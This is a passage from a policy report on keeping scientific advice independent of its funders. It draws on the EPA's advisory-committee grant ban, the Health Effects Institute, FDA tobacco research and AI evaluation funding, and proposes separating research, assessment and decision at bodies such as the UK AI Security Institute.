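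The EPA told GAO that it had deliberately cut the number of academics because a board that was 77% academic was unbalanced. At a 2019 House hearing, Courthouse News reported, the Republican congressman Ralph Norman also questioned the board's balance, noting that academics had once made up 80% of it. The argument has some merit, since state officials may know more than professors about how a pollution rule works in practice. But balance is a different aim from independence, and the agency was not especially careful about the independence of the people it appointed. GAO found that in fiscal year 2018 managers filled 20 seats on the Science Advisory Board and the air committee without the usual written shortlist from staff. Across eight committees, ethics officials had not signed off on 17 of the 74 financial disclosure forms that GAO checked.

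### What the courts decided

Opponents filed three lawsuits. Trial judges in Washington and Boston dismissed two of them, mainly because they thought courts could not review the directive, but appeals courts revived both in the spring of 2020. In New York, Cote ruled against the EPA that February and later struck down the ban.

The EPA lost because it had not explained its change of policy. US law allows an agency to make such a change if it gives reasons. The EPA's handbook had advised that winning a competitive grant should raise no question about a scientist's ability to advise on other projects, but Tatel wrote that Pruitt's memo contained "not a peep" about this. The agency also had not considered whether it might be excluding the people who knew most.

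Cote went through the EPA's records and found no example of a grant-holder giving biased advice. Most of the letters the agency produced in its defence contained other complaints, such as too few members from certain regions. The agency had apparently not checked what share of its advisers held grants. The Boston appeals court added that an agency must at least consider whether a new limit on membership would increase the influence of special interests, according to ArentFox Schiff's *First Circuit Decision Signals Vulnerability of EPA Directive*.

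None of these judges held that grants can never create a conflict of interest. Tatel rejected the argument that the government-wide ethics rules barred the EPA from setting stricter ones, and wrote that "nothing prevents EPA" from excluding people it used to appoint, provided it explains why. Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *DC Circuit Weighs in on EPA's Science Mandates* likewise describes the legal requirement as procedural. In June, the EPA announced that it would not appeal the New York ruling and would return to its earlier policies (EPA, 2020). It said any future blanket ban should be an ethics regulation, made with the agreement of the Office of Government Ethics. The ruling did not restore anyone's seat, because the court and the plaintiffs agreed that striking down the ban would not require the EPA to reopen its committees.

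Restoring the policy did not make the committees more secure. In March 2021 Michael Regan, who ran the EPA under President Biden, dismissed every member of the Science Advisory Board and the air committee and invited new applications. Two scientists sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, alleging that the administration had purged the committees to clear the way for its climate policies. The court ruled for the EPA in *Young v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2022). In January 2025 the second Trump administration dismissed the members of both committees again. Three administrations in a row have now remade the EPA's scientific committees, the last two without any rule about grants. Fear of dismissal may keep advisers from speaking freely as much as fear of losing a grant does.

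### What went wrong on the air-quality panels

The best evidence on how grant-holders behaved is a review by the EPA's inspector general, done at the request of Congress four years before the directive. The review, *EPA Can Better Document Resolution of Ethics and Partiality Concerns* (2013), covered 47 of the 126 people appointed to two air-quality committees and their panels over about fifteen years. The inspector general accepted that a research grant was not in itself a financial conflict of interest, but it could still raise a concern about independence if the committee was going to discuss the work the grant had paid for.

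Nine of the 47 cases had problems that staff had missed, failed to resolve or not properly documented. Seven concerned experts who might have been judging work they had helped to produce, and two concerned public statements. None arose merely because an expert held a grant. In two cases, experts had written chapters of the EPA's earlier scientific reviews of ozone and particles, then joined the panels that judged the next editions, which reused material from those chapters. The staff director answered that neither expert had worked on the new editions, which was true but did not address the reused material.

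Recusal, in which a member steps aside from a particular discussion, worked better when staff put it in writing. In two cases staff told members orally to stay out of discussions of their own studies, and the minutes do not show whether they did. In two others, the minutes began to record recusals after staff sent a written notice. Even then, six years after staff first noticed the problem, one expert attended a meeting on how to interpret a study the expert had taken part in, and the minutes do not show whether the expert stepped aside.

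The EPA's rotation rule had a similar gap. It limited committee members to six years to bring in fresh perspectives, but it did not cover the expert panels that supported the committees. When the inspector general counted both kinds of service on the air committee, 27 of 74 people had served for more than six years, and one had served for fifteen.

This evidence suggests that self-review and poor record-keeping were bigger problems than grants. It does not show that grants were harmless, because biased advice is hard to recognise and nobody seems to have compared the advice of members with and without grants. Members of the air committee twice wrote to the head of the agency urging pollution limits at the levels they had recommended, so they were willing to press their views on its political head. But other staff run the grants programme, and an adviser can defy the agency's head while staying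 on good terms with them.

### Competitive grants and contracts

The EPA's earlier policy followed a distinction in the White House budget office's December 2004 bulletin on peer review. According to the bulletin, if a scientist proposed a project and won funding for it in a peer-reviewed competition, there should generally be no question that the scientist can give the agency independent advice on other projects. The budget office was more doubtful about scientists with contracts or consulting work. It also considered a scientist less independent if the agency had helped design or run the study, as happens under a cooperative agreement.

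The reasoning is that an agency has little chance to influence research it did not conceive, by someone it did not choose alone. That makes sense for work already under way. It is less reassuring about the future, because the scientist will need another grant in a few years and knows who awards it. A rough way to compare the pressure on different advisers is

cost of criticism = fall in the chance of the next award × value of the award × chance that nobody else would pay

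The table applies this to an award of £200,000. The figures are invented.

| Adviser | Chance of next award if agreeable | Chance if critical | Chance that nobody else would pay | Expected cost of criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder of a grant that outside scientists award | 20% | 15% | 50% | £5,000 |
| Contractor whose client decides on renewal | 80% | 40% | 50% | £40,000 |
| Holder of a grant that agency staff help to shape, in a field with few funders | 40% | 25% | 80% | £24,000 |

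On these numbers, the contractor has eight times as much to lose as the first grant-holder, so the bulletin's distinction is worth keeping. But the scientist in the last row also holds a grant, and has an amount at stake closer to the contractor's. Most scientists do not calculate this before they speak, and some would enjoy a reputation for criticising a funder. Still, the pressure depends less on whether the award is called a grant or a contract than on how much say officials have over the next one and whether the scientist could find funding elsewhere.

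A government can therefore weaken the distinction without changing its conflict-of-interest rules. The grant rules the budget office proposed in May 2026 would do this by letting political appointees overrule peer reviewers. If those rules take effect, American grant-holders will lose much of the protection that led the same office to regard them as independent.

Under rules that EFSA, the European food safety agency, has applied since 2018, companies may provide no more than 25% of the annual research budget that one of its experts manages. Public money does not count towards the limit. EFSA bars employees of food or chemical companies from its scientific panels, and it generally treats past commercial ties as relevant for two years. This is nearly the reverse of Pruitt's directive, which restricted public money but not company money.

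EFSA is not a major funder of outside research, so its rules barely cover experts who depend on EFSA itself. Measuring funding as a percentage is still a good idea, because it shows how much an expert depends on the funder. Suppose AISI gives £100,000 to a professor who manages £1 million a year, and £200,000 to a small non-profit with an annual income of £300,000. The professor could carry on without the grant, but the non-profit would lose two-thirds of its income and probably some of its staff. Banning all grant-holders or ignoring grants altogether would treat the two the same.

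### AISI's research sponsors

An expert, whom AISI calls a "research sponsor", helps each shortlisted applicant refine a proposal. This typically takes two weeks for the Challenge Fund. In the first round of the Alignment Project in 2025, which offered up to £1 million per project, applicants described the problem in 500 words or fewer, and those shortlisted then spent four weeks on the full proposal with their sponsor, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. A panel that excluded the sponsors made the final assessment.

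The sponsor may stay involved after the award. The guidance provides for check-in meetings, and how often they happen depends partly on how much input the project needs from the sponsor. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, once the team has reported against agreed milestones. At the end of the project, AISI checks whether the team has achieved all the agreed outcomes.

Some of this is ordinary financial control. British public bodies normally avoid paying out grants before the recipient needs the money, and AISI makes each payment conditional on a report rather than on good results. But if a team discovers in month five that written questions cannot predict laboratory skill, that valuable finding may also be a missed milestone. A university can wait for a late payment while it discusses the problem with AISI, but a small non-profit that has spent £17,000 of its own money that month, one-twelfth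 of a £200,000 grant, may feel more pressure to agree quickly.

Whether these awards are closer to grants or to cooperative agreements depends on which features one considers. They resemble investigator-initiated grants in that researchers provide the original idea, AISI accepts proposals on topics it has not listed, and applicants compete for funding. US law defines a cooperative agreement by the agency's involvement while the recipient is doing the work, so a project whose sponsor helped with the application but was not involved after the award would legally be a grant.

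However, the design stage matters at least as much for judging independence. During those weeks a sponsor can persuade a team to change its outcome measure, drop a comparison group or use AISI's own software. The team has a strong reason to agree because it does not yet have the money. The budget office singled out joint design as a reason for doubt, and here it happens before every award. AISI's awards are therefore closer to cooperative agreements for this purpose, at least when the sponsor changed the method or continues to advise on it. The sponsor also gains a stake in the method and should not later judge it on AISI's behalf.

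AISI can address this without abolishing sponsors. A mathematician who has never worked on AI may need one to write a useful proposal, and AISI wants to attract such people. AISI could keep the first version of each proposal and record what the sponsor changed. It could treat the researcher as independent on other projects if the changes were minor, but should treat them as a collaborator if the sponsor redesigned the experiment.

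The same test would apply in the United States. The American center awards no grants, but it works with OpenMined under a cooperative research agreement, so OpenMined would be a poor choice to review the results.

### Recusal, rotation and bans in a small field

An outright ban is easy to enforce and spares officials from judging how much a particular grant matters. But the people a state evaluator funds are often the people who know the subject. Harvard Law School's *Courts Strike Down EPA Advisory Committee Directive* (2020) made this argument about the EPA, which directs its grants towards new problems, so the scientists who win them become the experts on questions that later reach the agency. In an article on the EPA's air advisers, The Washington Times (2015) quoted an EPA official, Christopher Zarba, as saying that the agency might be the only source of research money on a narrow subject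 such as ozone. Tests of whether AI models can help someone make a biological weapon are at least as narrow a subject.

A ban can also make a panel less independent overall. Suppose 40 people are qualified to review a biological test, of whom 16 hold AISI grants, 12 have ties to AI companies, and 12 have neither. Excluding the grant-holders leaves 24 people and raises the share with company ties from 30% to 50%. Something like this appears to have happened at the EPA. Excluding both groups leaves only 12 people. If the panel needs a virologist, a statistician and someone who has run a trial with human volunteers, there may be only one or two candidates for each place.

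Rotation also needs a large pool. If a panel of six serves for two years and then takes four years off, 18 people are needed before anyone can return. The 12 people with no ties are too few for this rotation, but allowing AISI's grant-holders to serve would bring the pool to 28. AISI could find more people abroad and in neighbouring fields, and could ask a scientific society for names, as the US Department of Energy has done with the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. Short terms also make sense because AI models change quickly. But AISI should count every kind of service towards the limit, or the same few people will move from one panel to another, as they did at the EPA.

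Recusal preserves the most expertise. It suits a committee that deals with many subjects, where a member can leave briefly while colleagues discuss that member's work. It is much less useful for a panel that exists to judge a single test, because a recused member has nothing left to do.

Deciding who should step aside is also harder when a field is small. The American rule lets advisers take part in a decision if it affects them only as members of a class. This is reasonable for vaccine trials, which involve many companies. But if only five teams in the world write biological tests for AI models, a ruling on whether such tests predict anything affects all five as a class and could also decide whether each gets another grant. An evaluator should not let members of a class that small vote on rulings that affect the class.

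The hypothetical institute could therefore sort its candidates by their connection to the decision. The university team that wrote the test and the institute's sponsor for the project should explain the test to the panel, answer questions, and then leave. Scientists with grants for other written tests should give evidence without voting, as should the laboratory team, which has its own result to defend. A statistician with a grant to study something unrelated, such as whether models can hide their intentions, could serve as a full member if the institute provided less than a quarter of their research budget. Company employees, and anyone who depends on a company for more than a quarter of their research money, should not vote.

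If the institute cannot fill a place under these rules, it can appoint the least conflicted candidate and publish the reason. The budget office accepted that agencies sometimes need a reviewer with a conflict of interest, and advised them to consider disclosing it. At least the chair should have no money from the institute or any developer. The chair could come from outside AI, since the job requires some experience of weighing conflicting trials and very little knowledge of language models.

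The institute should write all this down before the panel meets, and the minutes should record who left and when. The institute should also promise that nothing a member says will affect a grant already awarded. It cannot make a convincing promise about future grants while its staff help decide who gets them.

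## Putting another body between the agency and the researcher

The hypothetical institute could make its promise about future grants believable by letting an intermediary funder award them. An intermediary funder is a separate body that receives an agency's money and chooses or manages the research projects. The institute's staff would then have no grants to withhold from a critic.

Having outside scientists award the grant could greatly reduce what a scientist loses by criticising the agency. In the invented figures for advisers' incentives, criticism lowered the chance of another £200,000 award by 15 percentage points for the holder of a grant shaped by agency staff. With an 80% chance that nobody else would pay, the expected cost was £24,000. If outside scientists awarded the grant and criticism lowered the chance of another award by only five points, the expected cost would fall to £8,000.

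An intermediary has less effect on the other conflicts. The agency can still tell the intermediary what to fund, so it may keep control of the research agenda. The agency also decides whether to adopt the finished method, which is a milder form of self-review because the agency's staff did not pick the team.

### The Health Effects Institute

Since 1980 the EPA and the motor industry have paid for research through the Health Effects Institute (HEI), a non-profit that they fund jointly. In 1977 Congress had required vehicle makers to test how their emissions affect health. Greenbaum, HEI's president for many years, recalled in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (2022) that the EPA and the industry were on poor terms and that each produced defensive science that did little to advance understanding. The head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives wanted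 a better arrangement, so they set up HEI.

The head of the EPA and the main industry sponsors agree on who sits on the board of the Health Effects Institute (HEI). The board appoints two scientific committees without needing the sponsors' approval. In *HEI's Research and Review Processes*, the institute describes how the committees divide the work.

The Research Committee chooses the subjects, advertises for proposals and selects among them after an outside panel has judged their scientific quality. The board checks how the committee chose the studies before approving them. The committee follows each study through progress reports, workshops and site visits, but its involvement stops when the researchers submit their final report. The Review Committee, which had no part in choosing or overseeing the study, then examines it and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses. HEI publishes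 the commentary with the report, whatever the findings.

HEI therefore guards against self-review within the funder as well as separating the funder from the agency. The people who chose a disappointing study may want to defend it, but they do not write the assessment of it. HEI also takes no position on policy because, Greenbaum explained, the board did not want people to read later results as support for a position HEI had already taken. The hypothetical institute has this problem because it told ministers that the danger was serious.

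HEI's sponsors have much more influence over its research topics than over its findings. In its *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000), HEI claimed complete autonomy in setting its priorities. But it consults the sponsors on its five-year research plan, and Greenbaum listed responding to their needs as one of the plan's purposes. The federal record of HEI's latest EPA grant, which the contracts database HigherGov reproduces, describes the research topics as needs that HEI's public and private sponsors identified.

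The system adds administrative costs. In the year to June 2025, HEI spent $4.8 million on its main programme's studies and another $1.5 million on planning, selecting, managing and reviewing them, or about 32 cents for each dollar of research. HEI was also slow to produce results at first. When GAO examined it in 1986, in *Air Quality Standards*, the institute had 49 projects under way and had completed four.

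### Checking the studies behind the 1997 air-quality limits

HEI's best-known project checked research that the EPA had already used. The EPA based its 1997 limits on fine particles largely on two studies. The Harvard Six Cities study followed 8,111 people and compared death rates between more and less polluted cities. The American Cancer Society study covered more than 550,000 adults but had fine-particle readings for only about 295,000 of them. *The EPA's Fine Particulate Matter (PM2.5) Standards, Lung Disease, and Mortality* (Arnett, 2010) gives the relative risks as 1.26 for the Six Cities study and 1.17 for the American Cancer Society study. A relative risk of 1.26 means that, after allowing for differences such as smoking, death rates were 26% higher in Steubenville, Ohio, the most polluted of the six cities, than in Portage, Wisconsin, the least polluted.

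The limits were expensive, and outsiders could not check the numbers because the Harvard team had promised to keep participants' health records confidential. Critics attacked the work as secret science, according to Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates*. The EPA could not settle the argument itself, because it had helped pay for the Six Cities study and had based a major rule on both studies. The EPA, Congress and industry all asked HEI to investigate, according to the trade website DieselNet.

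The Health Effects Institute obtained access to the original data and commissioned a team led by the statistician Daniel Krewski. According to the institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study*, the team first audited a sample of the original records and tried to reproduce the published results. It then tested whether the results held under different statistical models and assumptions.

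The audit found some mistakes. For instance, the Harvard researchers had lost part of the follow-up for some participants, and correcting this added 928 person-years of observation and 14 deaths. But the team reproduced almost all the original numbers, including the 26% difference, and the corrections barely changed the main estimates.

In the second stage, the link between fine particles and deaths held up under most of the alternative analyses. The team also found, as the original researchers had not reported, that the link was stronger among people with less education and that in the American Cancer Society data it weakened when the team accounted for sulphur dioxide. The sulphur dioxide finding left open how much of the harm came from the particles themselves. HEI's reviewers then wrote a separate commentary on Krewski's work.

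HEI published the reanalysis in July 2000, three years after the EPA set the limits. It settled most of the argument about whether the original researchers had calculated their results correctly. It could not show that particles caused the deaths, because Krewski's team used the same study participants and pollution readings. Ten years later, in a critique published by the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, Arnett still called the associations weak and the limits a policy failure. But critics now had to argue about what the results meant, which is a more useful debate for a regulator.

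The reanalysis was credible partly because HEI's two sponsors, the EPA and industry, wanted different answers. The EPA would have been embarrassed if the studies had not held up, and industry would have been pleased. Neither could easily accuse HEI of working for the other.

### HEI's funding in 2025 and 2026

The balance between the sponsors has since become less even. These figures come from Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025).

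| Source of income | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grants for air-pollution research | $4.30 million | $2.22 million |
| EPA contracts for energy research | $2.38 million | $5.14 million |
| Industry | $5.27 million | $5.25 million |
| Other | $1.01 million | $0.64 million |
| Total | $12.97 million | $13.25 million |

The EPA paid more in total, but the share it paid through contracts, which usually give the client more control than grants, rose from 36% to 70%. HEI's energy programme has its own research and review committees, which should limit the effect of this shift. Grants may also have fallen partly because HEI's previous five-year grant was ending.

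However, the next grant was smaller. In September 2025 the EPA awarded HEI $15 million over five years, or $3 million a year. By comparison, EPOnline's *EPA Awards $25M to Support HEI Research on Air Quality* (2011) reported an award worth $5 million a year. If industry keeps paying what it paid in 2025, it will provide nearly two-thirds of the combined funding from industry and the EPA grant.

The money also now comes from a different part of the EPA. HigherGov lists the new grant's funding office as the Office of Air and Radiation, which writes the EPA's air-pollution rules. In February 2026 the EPA notified Congress that it planned to close its separate Office of Research and Development. The National Environmental Health Association (2026) urged Congress to refuse, arguing that the latest spending law did not allow the closure. The record lists the $15 million as already committed, so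 HEI does not have to ask for it again each year. But the proposed federal grant rules would let agencies cancel awards that no longer fit their priorities.

The record links the grant to three of the EPA's current goals, including restoring American energy dominance and bringing back jobs in the car industry. HEI's design relies on its sponsors disagreeing. If a government and an industry both want to hear that a product is safe, having two sponsors offers much less protection. HEI's committees may be as independent as ever, and nothing in its recent work suggests otherwise.

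### Tobacco research at the FDA

The FDA also regulates tobacco, and it uses another government agency as an intermediary between itself and researchers. A 2009 law gave the FDA authority over tobacco and requires manufacturers and importers to pay for the regulation through fees. Congress set the total at $712 million for 2019 and each later year, and divides it among companies by product type and market share. Part of the money pays for research.

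The FDA decides which subjects it needs to know about, such as how flavours affect whether teenagers start smoking. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) then advertises funding competitions. Panels made up mostly of non-government scientists score the proposals, and an advisory council reviews the scores. The FDA also helps decide which highly rated projects receive money, since each must relate to its legal powers. NIH staff manage the awards. In 2013 the two agencies announced the first 14 research centres under this system, at a cost of up to $273 million over five years. The awards were cooperative agreements, so government scientists remained involved in the work.

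The compulsory fee is the best feature of the arrangement, because a cigarette company cannot respond to an unwelcome study by withholding its contribution. And because Congress fixed the total, the FDA does not lose income when people smoke less. But the formula still leaves out e-cigarettes, which were rare in 2009 and later took up much of the FDA's attention.

There seems to be no thorough study of whether the arrangement has kept the research independent. NIH review probably protects the choice of individual projects, but the FDA still controls the agenda and uses the findings to justify its own rules. There is no equivalent of HEI's Review Committee to judge the finished research before the FDA uses it. The subjects of the grant competitions are also set in advance, and lobbying influenced NIH funding through grants of that kind.

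### AISI's three grant schemes

AISI has tried several arrangements, and the one that used an intermediary came first.

| Scheme | Who sets the questions | Who selects the projects | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | AISI | UK Research and Innovation runs the review; AISI makes the final choice | UK government |
| Challenge Fund | AISI | AISI | UK government |
| Alignment Project | AISI and its collaborators | AISI's research sponsors review first-stage bids; a separate panel and a selection board decide | Governments, philanthropies and companies |

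UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British research, ran the review for the Systemic Safety Grants, which paid up to £200,000 each for research on protecting society from the effects of AI. *Strengthening AI resilience*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), records over 300 applications. More than 150 outside reviewers narrowed these to 82. An expert panel, chaired by the chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company NCC Group, then assessed those on merit and potential impact, and AISI chose the final 20.

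AISI therefore picked about one in four of the shortlisted projects. The announcement includes no ranking, so applicants could not tell whether AISI followed the panel's order of merit or chose freely from the shortlist. If it followed the order, UKRI's review determined nearly all of the outcome. A free choice would have let AISI fill the programme with its favourite methods without funding any weak proposals. AISI could fix this by publishing the panel's order and explaining any departure from it.

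AISI also used the intermediary where it had the least to gain. Most of the 20 projects concern topics such as training workers, AI in the courts and disinformation during emergencies. They are unlikely to produce the official test for a dangerous capability, although one Oxford team is studying how to evaluate and certify AI agents that operate a computer. AISI itself runs the Challenge Fund competition, which covers security research closer to its own testing.

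The Alignment Project is much larger. AISI launched it in July 2025 with £15 million for research on making AI systems act as people intend, and by February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, and that 101 applications reached the second stage and 60 won grants.

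The Alignment Project's safeguards come mostly at the end of the process, although some apply earlier. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the institute considers conflicts of interest from the first stage onwards. It keeps research sponsors off the final assessment panel to avoid "advocacy bias", and a selection board then makes the funding decisions.

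But research sponsors also judge the quality of the short first-stage bids, and about 700 of the roughly 740 unsuccessful applications failed at that stage, some presumably because they were ineligible. The published timetable allowed one week for that stage. The independent panel then chose 60 projects from 101. It never saw the ideas that AISI's sponsors had turned down, so even a fair panel couldn't correct a blind spot those sponsors might share.

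HEI does the reverse, with outside scientists judging the proposals before its Research Committee chooses among them. AISI could adopt part of this by sending the final panel a random sample of the bids rejected at the first stage. If the panel would have shortlisted many of them, AISI would know that stage was too narrow.

The Alignment Project's advisory board raises a further difficulty. Board member Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that won a grant in the first round. The board also includes the head of Redwood Research, a scientist at Google DeepMind, and Zico Kolter, a professor who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. It is not clear that the advisory board influenced individual awards, and LawZero would be a strong candidate under any system, so AISI would have lost nothing by publishing who stepped aside from which decisions.

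### Canada's use of CIFAR

Canada included an intermediary when it set up its AI safety institute in 2024. The National Research Council, a government research body, carries out projects that the government directs. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity, runs a separate programme for projects that researchers propose. Officials who need a particular test can therefore request one without taking over CIFAR's academic programme.

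CIFAR also pays for the Canadian part of the Alignment Project. Amii (2026), an AI research institute in Alberta, announced that two of its researchers would receive $165,000 each for a year, with an option to extend. Two researchers at the Vector Institute in Toronto also won funding. The money comes from a Canadian charity, so these researchers have less reason to worry about offending AISI.

All four already held research chairs that CIFAR funds, and CIFAR coordinates the national AI strategy that supports both institutes. This overlap is hardly surprising in a country with a few strong AI centres, but it means a Canadian researcher who falls out with CIFAR may have few other places to go. As the intermediary, CIFAR has therefore taken over some of the power that the government gave up.

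### Money from the companies that AISI tests

The Alignment Project's supporters include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, government bodies in Canada and Australia, and several philanthropies. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million, about 21% of the fund. At an average award of around £450,000, that could pay for 12 of the 60 projects. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, OpenAI's Mia Glaese argued that no organisation could solve the hardest problems alone and that independent teams needed to test different assumptions.

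There is a good case for taking the money. Safety research benefits the companies, so it seems reasonable for them to bear some of the cost. Amazon also provides computing power that few universities could afford. AISI and the companies both want alignment research to succeed, so the conflict of interest is weaker than it would be for a test that could make a particular model look bad.

But AISI already relies on these companies for access to unreleased models. If it publishes a damaging report on an OpenAI model, OpenAI could now withdraw both its cooperation and its money. Losing £5.6 million would not threaten AISI, since that is less than a tenth of what it appears to receive from the government in a year. The researchers are more exposed, because a university team may lose a post if a grant ends early. HEI spreads this risk across the 19 vehicle and engine makers it lists as sponsors.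 If they had provided all its industry income in equal shares, losing one would have cost it about 2% of its budget.

The scoring rules matter more than the amount of funding. The AI Security Institute told applicants that each funder could review and score proposals by its own criteria, in addition to the independent panel's assessment. A philanthropy might use this to favour young researchers, a government to favour its own universities, and a company to avoid projects likely to find fault with its products. Neither the guidance nor the answers to applicants' questions include a rule that stops a company from scoring a proposal to study its own models, or that separates its scores from its funding decisions.

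A project that one company refuses to support can still go ahead if another funder pays for it. Suppose OpenAI declines to support a study of flaws in its training methods but pays for a study of mathematical theory that AISI had planned to fund. AISI can then fund the study of flaws with the money it saved. The company's preferences do little harm as long as AISI has enough unrestricted money to fill the gaps and the final board knows which gaps to look for. They do more harm if AISI's staff begin to leave out proposals that no company would like. HEI avoids the problem by keeping sponsors out of selection altogether.

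An intermediary can also shut down. In late 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies set up the AI Safety Fund with over $10 million. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, managed the fund so that the companies would not. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, and the Forum, which is the companies' own association, took over the fund. The Forum then awarded 11 grants worth more than $5 million, including several to test AI models' ability to help with biological or cyber attacks. The Forum may have chosen well, but Meridian's closure had ended the separation between the companies and the researchers.

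Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* cites Meridian's role as a precedent for a pooled industry fund with an independent operator. The idea is sound, but the founding agreement should name a successor.

The Alignment Project has an uncertain future. In February 2026 the government promised a second round of grants for that summer. AISI later said on its page *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expects to run other academic grants. Researchers who built teams around the first round now have to find money elsewhere, perhaps from the companies.

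### A clearinghouse that assigns the auditors

Other proposals deal with who tests the models rather than who funds the research. Developers often choose the outside firms that examine their models. In *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem* (2024), the US telecommunications agency NTIA reported a concern that such auditors could be captured by the companies that hire them. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questioned whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation would produce meaningful oversight.

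In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, published *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, which proposes a federal clearinghouse to oversee the firms that audit AI models. The clearinghouse would accredit firms that met minimum standards. Companies that chose to join would pay fees to support the auditors, including new ones. The clearinghouse, not the developer, would decide which auditor examined which model.

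There is good evidence for assigning auditors in this way. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors commonly reported readings just below the legal limit. Between 2009 and 2011 the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's regulator to assign auditors at random to a randomly chosen group of factories, pay them from a central fund and have other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so random assignment may explain only part of the improvement.

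AI would be a harder case. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney again, but there is no agreed way to measure how much a model would help someone build a weapon. If every accredited auditor used the same flawed written test, assigning auditors at random would not reveal the flaw.

The number of auditors is another problem, since random assignment means little if only three or four firms can do the work. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports political attacks on some of those firms over their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money into AI safety. The fees might attract new firms, but those would take years to gain experience.

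The voluntary fee is probably the weakest part of the plan. The developers with the most to hide would have the least reason to join, and those that did join could threaten to leave. Tobacco fees work better because companies must pay them. The Federation's own argument also raises doubts about who would run the clearinghouse. The Federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less able to act independently, and concludes that agencies should oversee private auditors instead of doing the testing themselves. But a president who can control an agency could also control the body that accredits the auditors and assigns their work.

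Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a rival plan in which the government would set safety standards and licensed private organisations would compete to verify that models met them. Competition might lower prices and bring in new methods, but if developers could choose their verifier, it would also reward the most lenient one, as it did in Gujarat.

Buying tests from companies raises similar questions for CAISSI, the American state evaluator. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported in October on DualChem, a test meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. Its maker, Scale AI, sold a 49% stake in 2025 to Meta, which develops AI models. DualChem may be an excellent test, but an agency would have more reason to trust it if someone with no connection to Scale, Meta or CAISSI had assessed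 it.

A clearinghouse could assign reviewers to tests as well as auditors to models, a use the Federation did not emphasise. In the running example, the hypothetical institute would submit its written test and the clearinghouse would choose the team to check it, so the institute could not pick a friendly laboratory.

### An intermediary for AI tests

HEI's separation of research from review is the feature most worth copying because it addresses both selection and self-review. NIH's role in tobacco research and UKRI's role in the Systemic Safety Grants help mainly with selection. The separation would also be affordable. HEI's total income in 2025 was about a sixth of AISI's apparent annual budget, and an AI version could begin by covering only research that might lead to official tests.

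In Britain, AISI could publish the broad questions it wants answered and give UKRI the money for outside test development. UKRI's reviewers would rank the proposals, and AISI could depart from the ranking only if it published its reasons. A second committee, with none of the same members, would judge each finished test before AISI used it for anything beyond provisional advice. AISI's staff could still answer applicants' technical questions, but they would no longer decide who got through the first round.

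AISI should keep some money outside this system. HEI took years to complete its early studies, and even the Alignment Project, which AISI ran itself, took five months after its application deadline to publicly announce the winners. AISI may need a test within days if a new model shows an unexpected ability. It could write one in-house or buy one under contract, and send it to the review committee afterwards. Alignment research that will never become a test also has less need for an intermediary.

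Company money should go to the intermediary, not to AISI, and companies should have no part in scoring proposals. A compulsory levy would be best because companies would still have to pay after an unfavourable report, but Britain would need a new law, and Parliament would have to decide which developers it covered. Until then, companies could pay several years' contributions in advance. This would remove the dependence on companies for money but not for access, since a company that had already paid could still refuse to let AISI test its next model.

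The government would also have to avoid what may be happening to HEI, where the public sponsor's goals have moved closer to the industry's. AISI now shares an office with the officials responsible for promoting AI, and UKRI depends on the same government. Philanthropies and foreign governments could provide some of the money and nominate some of the board members. Canada and Australia already support the Alignment Project, so they would be obvious partners.

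CAISSI has no grants programme. If Congress gives it one, the usual choice would be to have the National Science Foundation or NIH run the competitions. Both have long experience of peer review, but they answer to the same president as CAISSI, and under the proposed grant rules political appointees could overrule their reviewers. A non-profit with its own board and several years of funding already in hand would be harder to influence, though it might take longer to set up.

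## Separating research, assessment and decision

Even if another body awarded every grant for new tests, the hypothetical institute would still run the tests, interpret them and answer to the ministers who use its advice. Functional separation goes further than an intermediary funder by giving research, assessment and decision to different units or bodies, so that none judges its own work. In the running example, research produced the written test, assessment means working out whether to trust that test or the laboratory trial, and the decision is what ministers do about the model.

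Governments separate these functions in three ways, and each guards against something different.

| Form of separation | How it would work for AI tests | What it guards against | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall between units | One unit funds a test and another, with its own head, approves it | Staff defending a test they commissioned | Both units have the same director and budget |
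| Separate agencies | One body funds the test and another decides whether to use it | A director protecting the agency's earlier work | Both bodies may answer to the same minister |
| Independence from ministers | A law fixes the term of the agency's head and limits dismissal | Political pressure on findings | The agency can still defend its own tests |

An agency can have any one of these protections without the others. If Parliament made AISI fully independent of ministers, AISI would still be judging tests it had paid for. If the hypothetical institute separated its research and assessment staff, the dispute over the written test would go to people who had never worked with the university team, but they would report to the director who told ministers that the danger was serious.

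### Arguments for and against splitting an agency

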